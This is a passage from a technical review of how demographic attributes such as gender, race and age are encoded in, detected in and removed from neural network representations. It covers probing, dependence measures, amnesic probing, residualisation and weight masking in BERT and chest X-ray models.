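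"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels given the representation, and tests this measure on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random tags. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers correctly predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, so a six-point gap in accuracy corresponded to a fivefold difference in code length. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but those tags still needed the longer code. Code length also varied less than accuracy with the size of the probe, which makes it harder for an auditor to get a desired answer through the choice of probe.

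Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the online code to about 396,000 short biographies. They probed every layer of several encoders (language models that turn text into representations), including BERT and RoBERTa. They measured compression, which is the code length at one bit per label divided by the length of the online code. The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its values make sense only when the ratio is defined as it is here. For comparison, they probed the same architectures with random weights.

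The amount of gender information in the first layers varied from model to model. It then fell, and near the final layers gender was harder to extract from the trained networks than from the random ones. The amount rose to its peak in the last layer, where compression was 23.47 for BERT-base and 23.08 for BERT-large, or about 0.04 bits per label. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that larger models store more gender information, but these two figures don't support that.

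Retraining BERT-large on text whose gendered terms had been replaced lowered the figure to 11.98, while applying the same method after ordinary training lowered it only to 20.34. Training the encoders to predict people's occupations also reduced the encoding, often below the random-weight baseline. The paper calls any encoding clearly above that baseline "gender bias", although the probes measured only encoding.

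### Are identity groups linearly encoded?

Gender may be an unusually easy case. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compared linear probes with nonlinear ones (networks with one hidden layer) on a much wider range of identity groups, using eight datasets and models from 11 families. On average, the linear probes did slightly better, by 0.08 standard deviations. The nonlinear probes did better on two datasets, one of them Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments.

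To check whether the nonlinear probes' advantage came from overfitting, the team trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Nonlinear probes trained on Jigsaw still outperformed linear ones, but those trained on SBIC, a smaller hate-speech dataset, did consistently worse than linear ones. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples, so whether a flexible probe is worth using may depend on the amount of training data.

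The results from Schröder and colleagues do not establish that identity groups in general are linearly encoded. They measured performance with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores the group's share of the data instead of 0.5. On the two smaller hate-speech datasets, the linear probes averaged between 0.08 and 0.31. Those scores may be well above chance for rare groups, but they are far from reliable recognition. A tie between two weak probes also does not show how the information is stored. The labels in these datasets record which groups a comment mentions or attacks, not who wrote it.

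On biographies from the same source as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's, linear probes scored 1.00 for every model family except one, where they scored 0.97. The gender labels come from pronouns. If the pronouns are still in the text, a model can encode gender almost perfectly just by tracking "he" and "she", so Garg's floor would be high here.

### A disputed result in text models

The best-known disagreement over probes concerns adversarial training, a method meant to stop a network from encoding an attribute. A second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the network's representation, Z. At the same time, the network is trained to do its main task and to make the adversary fail.

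Elazar and Goldberg trained networks on tweets in this way until the adversary was right about half the time, no better than guessing. They then froze each network and trained a new probe, which they called an attacker, on its representations. For a network trained to classify sentiment, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, down from 64.5% without adversarial training. For networks trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, it reached 63.1% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. The attacker had the same design and training data as the adversary. Its task was probably easier because the representations it learned from were fixed, while those the adversary learned from kept changing to make prediction harder.

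*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether attackers, the classifiers trained to recover demographic attributes from a representation, learn anything that generalizes beyond their training data. The age and gender data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. The first test used tweets by users who did not appear in the training data. The attackers still worked on these tweets, but adversarial training lowered their accuracy from 56.8% to 53.7% for gender and from 67.9% to 53.5% for age.

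Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to other datasets. On new tweets by 100 authors, the gender attacker's accuracy was 50.9% without adversarial training and 52.6% with it. On another Twitter dataset, it was 51.6% without and 50.7% with. Results on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media were mostly at chance, although the age attacker still reached 55.1% on blogs after adversarial training. They concluded that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, and that the networks' representations were not biased with respect to gender or age.

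The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. The team did not train new attackers on the new collections. The original attackers' failure shows that their particular rule did not carry over, but a different rule might have worked on the new tweets. Nor did the team retest race, which had given Elazar and Goldberg their strongest results. Elazar and Goldberg had tried their race attacker on 166,000 unseen tweets from the same corpus, where accuracy rose to 59.7%. (The race labels were themselves predictions, based partly on the words in the tweets, so race was bound to be unusually easy to recover.)

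The two papers are compatible. Elazar and Goldberg showed that an adversary's failure to recover an attribute does not prove that the attribute is gone, and Barrett and colleagues say they do not dispute this. They showed that a probe that succeeds on a held-out part of one collection may still fail on people outside that collection. An auditor who wants to claim that a probe works more broadly has to test it on data from another source, and should also retrain it there to find out whether the attribute is absent or merely encoded differently.

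### Looking beyond the probe score

Glocker and colleagues made an early attempt to go beyond probe accuracy for chest X-rays. They started from the idea that two tasks can share features without having anything else in common. Suppose Z has two unrelated entries, the disease score is their sum, and a patient's group depends only on their difference. Both tasks use both entries, and a probe would recover the group perfectly, but knowing the group would not help predict the disease score. A probe alone can't distinguish this case from one in which disease and group lie along the same direction.

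Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the original network, which suggests that race and sex added little useful information. The result could also mean that the original network was already using them, but they argue that race would then have been about as easy to recover from the original network as from the joint one. The average AUROC for race was about 0.17 lower for the original network.

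In the original network, the direction in which the representations varied most separated patients with and without disease. Men and women did not differ significantly along it, and of the three comparisons between racial groups, only the one between Asian and Black patients was significant. In the joint network, sex dominated the direction of greatest variation, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to one another, so even a strong encoding of race was largely separate from the encoding of disease.

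Examining the directions along which patients vary most is more informative than a probe score, but it can miss a direction with little variation that still affects the output because the prediction layer gives it a large weight. On test data resampled to equalise the groups' sizes, ages and disease rates, the scores for pleural effusion were still distributed differently for Black patients. The false-positive rate was 18% for Black patients and 21% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they did not rule it out.

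### What follows from a high score

The reported AUROC of 0.78 for recognising Black patients means that someone with this network's representations and enough labelled examples can train a linear classifier to pick out Black patients better than chance. Given a new Black patient and a new patient from another group in the same population, the classifier gives the Black patient the higher score 78% of the time.

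Recovering race from a model's representation Z with a probe does not establish that training on disease put the information there, or that the same probe would work at another hospital. An outsider would need access to Z and a way to train a classifier to recover race this way. The probe's weights identify a direction in Z, not the model parameters through which race might affect a diagnosis.

Even a clearly encoded attribute may not influence the output. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on a small Llama model classified the names signed at the end of messages as women's or men's with 71.7% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's responses.

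Poor performance by a linear probe can sometimes show that the model's disease score doesn't rank one group above the other. In a typical network, the disease score and the probe's score are both based on weighted sums of the entries of Z. If no weighted sum ranks one group above the other on a given population, the disease score can't either. Establishing this takes a large sample and a well-trained probe, and even then a nonlinear classifier might recover the attribute.

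## Whether predictions depend on the attribute

A successful probe shows that a model encodes the attribute, but not whether the model's output is associated with the attribute or whether the model uses the encoded information. A table of outputs and group labels is enough to check for an association, but testing for use requires an intervention.

A model that makes no mistakes can still make predictions that are associated with an attribute it doesn't use. Suppose the hospital had a classifier that flagged every patient with the disease and nobody else. It would flag 200 of the 1,000 patients in group 0 and 500 of the 1,000 in group 1, so its decisions would be associated with group membership even if it had learned only to recognise the disease.

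### Measuring the association

The simplest measure is the **parity gap**, the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. For the perfect classifier it is 0.50 − 0.20, or 0.30.

Another option is the AUROC for guessing the group from the decision. In a random pair with one patient from each group, the classifier flags only the group 1 patient 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8) and gives both patients the same decision 50% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, as mentioned earlier.

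**Mutual information** is the amount by which the decision reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(Ŷ; A) = H(A) − H(A | Ŷ)

H is entropy, which for two groups with shares p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The hospital's groups are equal in size, so H(A) is one bit. Group 1 makes up 71% of the 700 flagged patients, which leaves 0.863 bits of uncertainty about a flagged patient's group. It makes up 38% of the other 1,300, which leaves 0.961 bits. The weighted average is 0.927, so the mutual information is about 0.073 bits. The groups' flag rates differ by 30 percentage points in the same 2,000 decisions, so a mutual information that seems negligible can accompany a large gap.

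Scores can carry much more information about the group than decisions do. The earlier model with a group weight of 1.39 gave patients with the finding a score of 67% in group 0 and 89% in group 1, and gave patients without it 5% and 18%. With a threshold of 50%, the model flags every patient with the finding and no one else. But anyone who sees the score can tell which group the patient is in, because no score occurs in both groups.

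The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these scores and the group is only 0.44, because it measures how well a straight line fits, and the group alternates as the scores rise. In a more extreme example from *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), a number uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 has zero correlation with its own square.

**Maximal correlation** avoids this problem. It is the highest Pearson correlation obtainable after applying any function to each variable:

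ρ*(R, A) = max over f and g of corr(f(R), g(A))

Maximal correlation is zero only if the variables are independent, and it is one if there is a strict dependence between them, as *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains. For the scores above it is 1, since some function turns each score into the right group. For the perfect classifier's decisions it is 0.31, the same as the Pearson correlation, because a function of a yes/no variable can only relabel its two values. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) recommends the measure partly because it works for both discrete and continuous data. With continuous data, though, the best functions are hard to find, so researchers usually approximate them.

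The **Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion** (HSIC) compares pairs of patients instead, using a kernel, which is a function that rates how similar two values are. HSIC is high if patients with similar outputs also tend to belong to the same group. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) notes that with suitable kernels HSIC can detect any departure from independence, so *Rényi Fair Inference* goes too far in claiming that maximal correlation captures higher-order dependence and HSIC does not. The drawback of HSIC is that its value depends on the kernel and on the units. With the simplest kernel, HSIC is the squared covariance, which is about 0.006 for the perfect classifier. Coding the classifier's decisions as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 would raise that to 0.56 without changing anything about the patients.

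### Association given the true label

Because group 1 has more disease, even a perfect classifier's predictions are associated with group membership on all these measures. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the measures separately for sick and healthy patients. For yes/no decisions, zero association among both sick and healthy patients is equivalent to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies.

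Whether the model with the group weight passes this test depends on the threshold. At 50% it passes, because it flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. If a screening programme instead recalled everyone with a risk above 10%, the model would flag everyone in group 1 but still only patients with the finding in group 0. The false-positive rate would then be 100% in group 1 and 10% in group 0.

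Still, a model's predictions can be associated with the group among patients with the same true label even if the model doesn't use the group. Suppose group 1 mostly attends a clinic with an older scanner, which shows the finding in 60% of sick patients, while newer scanners show it in 80%. A model that looked only for the finding would miss more sick patients in group 1, even with no information about who belonged to it.

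A parity gap of zero does not prove that a model makes no use of the group. The finding appears in 24% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. If a model flags a share p of patients with the finding and a share q of those without it in both groups, its parity gap is 0.21 × (p − q). That is zero only if p equals q, which means the flags are unrelated to the finding. To reach parity while still detecting the finding better than chance, the model would have to treat the groups differently.

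### Comparing predictions with labels

If the correct labels are associated with gender, some association in the predictions is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much association a model adds. They compared how well a classifier, the attacker, could guess a photographed person's gender from the correct labels and from the model's predictions. They used equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

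On COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them, the attacker guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the labels and 70.5% from the model's predictions. The model made many mistakes, which should make gender harder to guess. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the predictions. The attacker's accuracy on these noisy labels was 60.5%, about ten points below its accuracy on the predictions. On imSitu, where the labels are activities such as cooking, the gap was 20 points.

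They then discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women:

| Dataset | Guess from correct labels | Guess from equally inaccurate labels | Guess from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% |

Balancing almost eliminated the association in the labels, but the excess in the predictions stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labelled. If children appear more often in photographs of women and in photographs of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking even when men and women cook equally often in the data.

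However, the comparison probably overstates the excess. The attacker saw yes/no labels in one case and the model's unrounded scores in the other, and as the hospital example shows, scores can reveal a person's group even when decisions don't. A model's errors also need not resemble random flips. But a better attacker might extract more from the predictions, so each of the attacker's results is a lower bound. The balanced results are good evidence that equalising the labels does not make predictions independent of gender, but they don't establish that the models used an encoding of gender rather than cues such as children, clothes or kitchens.

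### Changing the attribute in the input

If the attribute is one of the model's inputs, an auditor can test whether the model uses it by changing it and checking whether the output changes. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (Maughan and Near, 2020) proposed a quick version of this test called **prediction sensitivity**. It measures how steeply the model's score R changes as the attribute A changes slightly, which is the size of the gradient, |∂R/∂A|. Neural network software already computes gradients for training, so this takes little extra computation, and it gives a separate figure for each person.

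Maughan and Near tested their sensitivity measure on a small network trained to predict income from the Adult census records. The network predicted a high income for women at 0.53 times the rate for men. Its predictions were substantially sensitive to both gender and race, but on average they were most sensitive to "relationship", a feature with values such as "husband" and "wife". When Maughan and Near discarded the predictions that were most sensitive to gender, the remaining ones were more equal between men and women.

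The paper acknowledges two limits of the measure. If a model ignores the gender column but relies on "relationship", its sensitivity to gender is low even though its predictions still depend on a proxy for gender. The scale also differs between networks, so a value of 0.1 may be high for one and low for another.

A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change at one point, whereas a person's recorded group usually changes from 0 to 1. In the model with the group weight, the gradient is 1.39 × R × (1 − R). For a group 0 patient with the finding, the gradient is 0.31, but moving the patient to group 1 raises the score by only 0.22. For a group 0 patient without the finding, the gradient is 0.07 and the real change is 0.13. When A is an input, switching it and running the model again is safer than relying on the gradient.

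The hospital's actual network has no input for A, so an auditor would have to edit the scan. Editing is fairly easy for some text, where "he" can become "she", but much harder for X-rays, where the features that distinguish racial groups are still unclear.

Crude edits to images can remove information the model needs and still leave the attribute detectable. Wang and colleagues found that blacking out faces in COCO lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Blacking out a rectangle around each person lowered it to 64.0%, but the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identified objects, fell from 53.8 to 41.8, presumably because the rectangles also covered many of the objects.

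### Removing the attribute from the representation

It is often easier to edit Z. **Amnesic probing**, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, removes a property from a model's representation and measures how much worse the model performs. They tested it on the language model BERT, with grammatical properties in place of demographic ones. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from Z.
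2. Remove from Z the directions the probe relied on.
3. Repeat with new probes until none can beat always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered Z to the model's original prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Any damage to Z could lower accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions from Z. If this lowered accuracy as much as removing the property did, the drop would not be evidence that the model used the property. The second gave the true values of the property back to the model and retrained its later layers. If accuracy did not recover, the procedure had removed something else as well.

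Probes predicted a word's part of speech, in 12 broad classes, with 92% accuracy. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes also predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. Finding no effect is therefore evidence only about the computation after the edited layer.

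Across six properties, the probe's accuracy showed no correlation with the harm done by removing the property. Six is a small sample, and the accuracies are hard to compare because guessing alone scored from 11% to 86%, depending on the property. The phrase result is clearer evidence that a model can encode something without using it at that stage.

Some of the large effects came from the removal method. For grammatical relations between words, the repeated probes had removed 738 directions from BERT's representation, which has only 768 entries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that in two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones. It then tested a gentler method, which removes one direction per class, based on the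 difference between that class's average representation and the average of the rest. Removing grammatical relations this way lowered accuracy from 94% to 79%, compared with 9% under the first method, and removing random directions had almost no effect. BERT therefore appears to use this information, but far less than the first method implied. The problem should be smaller for sex, where one direction separates the two averages.

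### What the cost of removal measures

**Residualisation**, a related method, uses a regression to predict each entry of Z from the attribute and subtracts the prediction. With two groups, this essentially means subtracting each group's average Z from its members' representations. A researcher then trains a new disease classifier on what is left and calculates the drop in AUROC.

For the hospital's perfect classifier, suppose Z is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The group averages are 0.2 and 0.5. After subtracting each group's average, sick patients have a value of 0.8 or 0.5 and healthy ones have −0.2 or −0.5. Removing the linear information about the group therefore leaves the AUROC at 1, even though the parity gap was 0.30, because every sick patient still ranks above every healthy one.

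Now suppose Z has two entries, one for the finding and one for the group. A classifier with the best weights has an AUROC of 0.893. Deleting the group entry lowers it to 0.850, but residualisation lowers it to 0.807 because it also changes the finding entry. The finding is more common in group 1, so residualisation subtracts more from that entry there (0.45 instead of 0.24). Among patients with the finding, those in group 1 then rank below those in group 0, although they are more likely to be ill. Half of the fall from 0.893 to 0.807 therefore comes from distorting a legitimate disease feature.

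An unchanged AUROC shows only that a new classifier can do equally well without the attribute's linear component. The original classifier might still have given that component some weight, and individual patients' scores might change even if the AUROC does not.

### Twenty-four attributes in chest X-rays

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied residualisation with six pretrained models and 230,697 frontal X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. None of the models had been trained on those images. The attributes were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each attribute and model, the researchers measured the fall in AUROC for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, which gave 1,440 results.

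How well a linear probe could recover an attribute was a poor guide to the cost of removing it:

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Average strength of association with findings | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
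| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recover, reduced performance the most. Removing age caused the third-largest drop, 0.012, but Kim and colleagues report a different measure of encoding for age.

The association in the table is the absolute logarithm of the odds ratio, averaged over the findings. An odds ratio divides the odds of a finding among people with an attribute by the odds among everyone else. In the hospital, the odds ratio is 4, and its logarithm is the group weight of 1.39. So the more an attribute changes the odds of a finding, the more a classifier can gain from using it.

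This association explained 50.6% of the variance in performance loss from removal. Among the 22 yes/no attributes, adding the probe's AUROC explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order in all six models, so the order probably depends more on the data than on the particular network. However, six models are too few to rule out a small difference between them.

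Odds ratios leave much of the drop in performance unexplained. Race and age had similar average associations with the findings (0.237 and 0.226), yet removing age reduced performance eight times as much. Kim and colleagues attribute this to race being strongly associated with only a few findings, largely through other diagnoses. The relationship between odds ratios and the drop in performance predicted the drop fairly well for attributes left out of the regression, but for four of the ten findings it did worse than guessing the average drop.

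The 0.018 also does not show that the classifiers first recognise heart failure and then infer the findings from it. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so subtracting it probably damages the representation of those findings, as in the two-entry example. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an association, not as evidence that a model relies on the attribute itself.

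### How much a linear measure can miss

After residualisation, a small neural network could still recover sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. A linear disease classifier can't use most of this remaining information, so the linear measure suits the frozen models that Kim and colleagues studied. The measure is less informative when a hospital adds a nonlinear classifier or retrains the whole network.

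In the first of two nonlinear checks, they used a neural network to residualise age and body-mass index, the two continuous attributes, and the ranking of all 24 attributes stayed the same. In the second, they removed five attributes after a nonlinear transformation of Z, with random directions as a control. Removing heart failure or age still worsened predictions the most, and removing sex or race the least. But the effect for sex and race was now about a fifth of that for heart failure, compared with about a twelfth for race and even less for sex in the linear test. The order is therefore fairly secure, but the near-zero effects for sex and race in the linear test may partly reflect the choice of a linear method.

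Overall AUROC is also a poor measure of unequal treatment. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, which lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the differences in AUROC between men and women, and between age groups, almost unchanged. Removing race only reduced the AUROC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070. However, comparing AUROC within groups can't detect the dependence described earlier, in which a model adds a constant to one group's log-odds.

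*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* did look at decisions. Its experiment removed the linear information about sex, race and age together from two models' representations of CheXpert scans, then trained small neural networks on the result. Disease AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, but decisions changed considerably. Before the removal, the underdiagnosis rate (the share of patients with disease whom a model classifies as healthy) was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, by 16.7 points in one model and 13.6 in the other. The removal reduced these gaps to 5.4 and 10.1 points. The confidence intervals are based on three training runs, and because the experiment removed all three attributes at once, the effect may not be due to age information alone.

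### Does stronger encoding mean less equal treatment?

Kim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with an earlier and larger experiment. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, settings and method for reducing bias. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could recover an attribute and compared this with the gap in error rates between groups.

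Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that identified healthy scans, 0.71 for race in networks that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detected a collapsed lung. Choosing the network with the weakest encoding also led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data.

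The two teams measured different things:

| | Kim and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frozen, with a new linear classifier | Trained on X-rays for one disease task |
| What varied in the comparison | The attribute | The network, for a given attribute |
| What they compared with encoding | The fall in AUROC after removal | The gap in error rates between groups |

Both results can be correct, because one compares attributes and the other compares networks. Sex may be easy to recover but of little use for diagnosis, and the networks that encode age most strongly may still have the most unequal error rates. Parikh and colleagues offer a possible link between the results. All their normally trained models encoded demographic information more strongly than accurate prediction required, so a network might be able to encode less of it without becoming less accurate.

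Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, but the correlations alone don't establish this, since a training setting such as the learning rate could affect both encoding and error rates. Their better evidence is that some training methods designed to remove group information or protect the worst-off group narrowed the gaps while keeping similar AUROCs. But retraining can change much more than the encoding of one attribute.

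Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the encoding more directly. They trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, with a second output that predicted age. They adjusted this output's influence on the shared layers so that training either strengthened or weakened the encoding of age, then checked whether the fairness of the predictions changed with it.

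In the original data, stronger encoding of age was only weakly correlated with less equal error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The team then dropped some older patients without the condition and some younger patients with it, which made age a better predictor of the condition. The correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was not significant.

Networks that encoded age equally strongly could also differ greatly in fairness. When a new output layer could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data. This fits both the odds-ratio result and the earlier derivation, in which a network benefits from information about the group only if the group helps to predict the label.

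Even when an attribute is correlated with the label, a network's encoding of it may not be what makes the network less accurate for some groups. Brown and colleagues also studied a network that diagnosed skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients. But strengthening or weakening the encoding of age had no significant effect on that disparity, so the encoding probably did not cause it.

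## Small sets of weights that carry the attribute in fine-tuned classifiers

Researchers edit a network's trained weights to find out which ones an attribute acts through. In the limiting case derived earlier, setting a single weight to zero removed the model's direct dependence on the group. A real network can have millions of weights, so researchers first need a way to choose which ones to edit.

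### Ranking weights by how much they change

Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method now known as the **Confounding Filter**. A confounding factor here is anything a network might use to predict the label but shouldn't, such as a patient's sex or the contrast dye in a scan. The method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the task, such as detecting a disease.
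2. Freeze the layers that compute Z, and retrain the classifier on top of them to predict the attribute instead.
3. Record how much each of the classifier's weights changes during this retraining.
4. Go back to the disease classifier from step 1 and set the weights that changed most to zero.

The score for weight i is the average size of its changes over the n steps of retraining:

π_i = (1/n) × Σ |Δφ_{i,t}|

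Here Δφ_{i,t} is the change in weight i at step t. Wang, Wu and Xing zeroed roughly the top 20% to 25% of weights. The attribute labels can come from a different dataset than the disease labels, which helps when nobody has recorded both for the same patients.

The filter was tested on four medical tasks. Filtering out patient identity raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.7% in a network that outlined part of the heart. Filtering out student identity raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.0% in a network that detected confusion from brainwaves. Only the brain tumour experiment targeted gender. Most of its networks improved, but one got worse. All its healthy images were MRA scans and all its tumour images were CT scans, so a network could have told them apart by the type of scan.

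Wang, Wu and Xing did not measure the gap between men and women, and better accuracy alone does not establish that a network depends less on gender. Their evidence that the task and the confounding factor use different weights was a plot of eight weights, which changed at different rates in the two phases of training.

The ranking also has a more basic weakness, which is that a high score means changing a weight helps the network learn the attribute, not that the weight made the original predictions depend on it. Suppose that retraining the earlier prediction layer to predict sex steadily moves its weight for fluid around the lungs from 3 to 0 and its weight for sex from 0 to 2. The fluid weight has changed more, so a filter that zeroed one of the two would delete the only weight the disease prediction needs. If the sex weight had changed more, the filter would have zeroed a weight that was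 already zero.

The score also ignores whether a weight increases or reduces the model's dependence on the attribute. Some weights may reduce it, and zeroing those would strengthen the dependence. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) reports a similar problem in a small language model, where zeroing at most 40 neurons shifted bias in both directions.

### Searching a whole language model

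The Confounding Filter edits only the classifier at the end of the network, but fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a particular task, usually changes weights in every layer. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding et al., 2025) therefore extends the search to all of a BERT model fine-tuned to detect dementia from speech transcripts.

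Their **Extended Confounding Filter** retrains the dementia model to predict the speaker's gender. The first round changes only the final classifier. Each later round unfreezes one more layer, from the top layer down to the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. After each round, the filter normalises the changes within each weight matrix, finds the 15% of weights that changed most, and sets the weights in those positions to zero in the original dementia model. BERT needs 14 rounds because it has 12 layers between the embeddings and the classifier.

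The Dual Filter needs only two rounds of training. It starts with two identical copies of the pretrained model and fine-tunes one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender. The gender copy is trained only on healthy speakers, so it can't learn to use signs of dementia to predict gender. The method then ranks each copy's weights, excluding the final classifier, by how much they changed during fine-tuning, and compares the top k% of the two rankings.

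Here is an invented case with ten weights and k set to 40, so that each list contains four weights:

| Weight | Change in dementia model | Change in gender model | In the top four of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | dementia |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | dementia |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | both |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | both |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | gender |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | gender |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | neither |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | neither |
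| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | neither |

The dementia list is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the gender list is {3, 4, 5, 6}. Sheng and colleagues tried three masks, each a set of weights to zero in the dementia model:

- The intersection mask zeroes {3, 4}, the weights on both lists.
- The difference mask zeroes {5, 6}, the weights on the gender list only.
- The union of these two masks zeroes {3, 4, 5, 6}, the whole gender list.

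The difference mask removes weights 5 and 6, which barely changed while the model was learning to detect dementia, so they mostly hold what BERT learned in pretraining. The mask looks like the safest choice because it spares every weight that changed a lot, but if the model came to depend on gender during fine-tuning, weights 3 and 4 are more likely to hold that dependence. Zeroing a weight also deletes its pretrained value, so resetting the weights to their pretrained values would be a cleaner test of what fine-tuning added.

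### The dementia experiments

Sheng and colleagues used two collections of transcripts. In DementiaBank, 290 people describe a picture of a kitchen, and 69% of the women and 62% of the men have dementia. The Carolinas Conversation Collection supplied 394 transcripts of interviews with 70 people. People with dementia account for 32% of the women's transcripts and 41% of the men's.

They first fine-tuned BERT on each collection and compared its PR-AUC for men and women. The scores differed by 0.055 in DementiaBank and 0.152 in the interviews. After they balanced the data by discarding transcripts from the larger groups, the differences were 0.068 and 0.102, both still statistically significant.

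Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that gender confounds dementia detection whatever the mix of speakers. But a gap that remains after balancing doesn't on its own show that the model uses gender. It could also arise if, for example, one sex had milder dementia that was harder to detect.

The main experiments deliberately made gender a misleading cue for dementia. Half the speakers were women and half had dementia, but the team varied α, the rate of dementia among women divided by the rate among men, and tested each model on data with the ratio inverted. When α was 0.2 in training, one in six women and five in six men had dementia, and the test data swapped these rates.

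For the training data, the earlier formula gives men an offset of about 3.2 in the log-odds of dementia, more than twice the hospital's 1.39. In the test data, the same offset would have the wrong sign. A model that had learned to use gender should therefore do badly on the test, and performance did fall as α moved away from 1.

Masking only the final classifier, as the original filter did, was not enough to fix this. Masking BERT's upper layers did little harm to dementia detection and sometimes improved it, but extending the masks to the lower layers, and especially to the word embeddings, damaged it badly. Zeroing 25% or 35% of each matrix instead of 15% lowered performance sharply once several layers were masked. In some set-ups, zeroing 5% was enough to reduce the gap between men and women substantially.

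The best-documented result comes from the Dual Filter on DementiaBank with α at 0.2. Zeroing 10% of the weights with the intersection mask lowered the gap between men's and women's false-positive rates from 0.22 to 0.03, while PR-AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The parity gap, measured on test data where dementia was equally common in both sexes, also fell substantially with both methods. The union mask harmed dementia detection more than the other two.

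The fall from 0.22 to 0.03 is based on few people. Each test set had 150 examples, 75 of them from women. Five in six of those 75 came from women with dementia, which left only 12 or 13 from healthy women. One more false positive among these would raise the women's false-positive rate in that test set by about 8 points. The design also needed 750 examples across the training, validation and test sets, but DementiaBank had only 290 transcripts to draw on, so many examples were duplicates. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken their findings.

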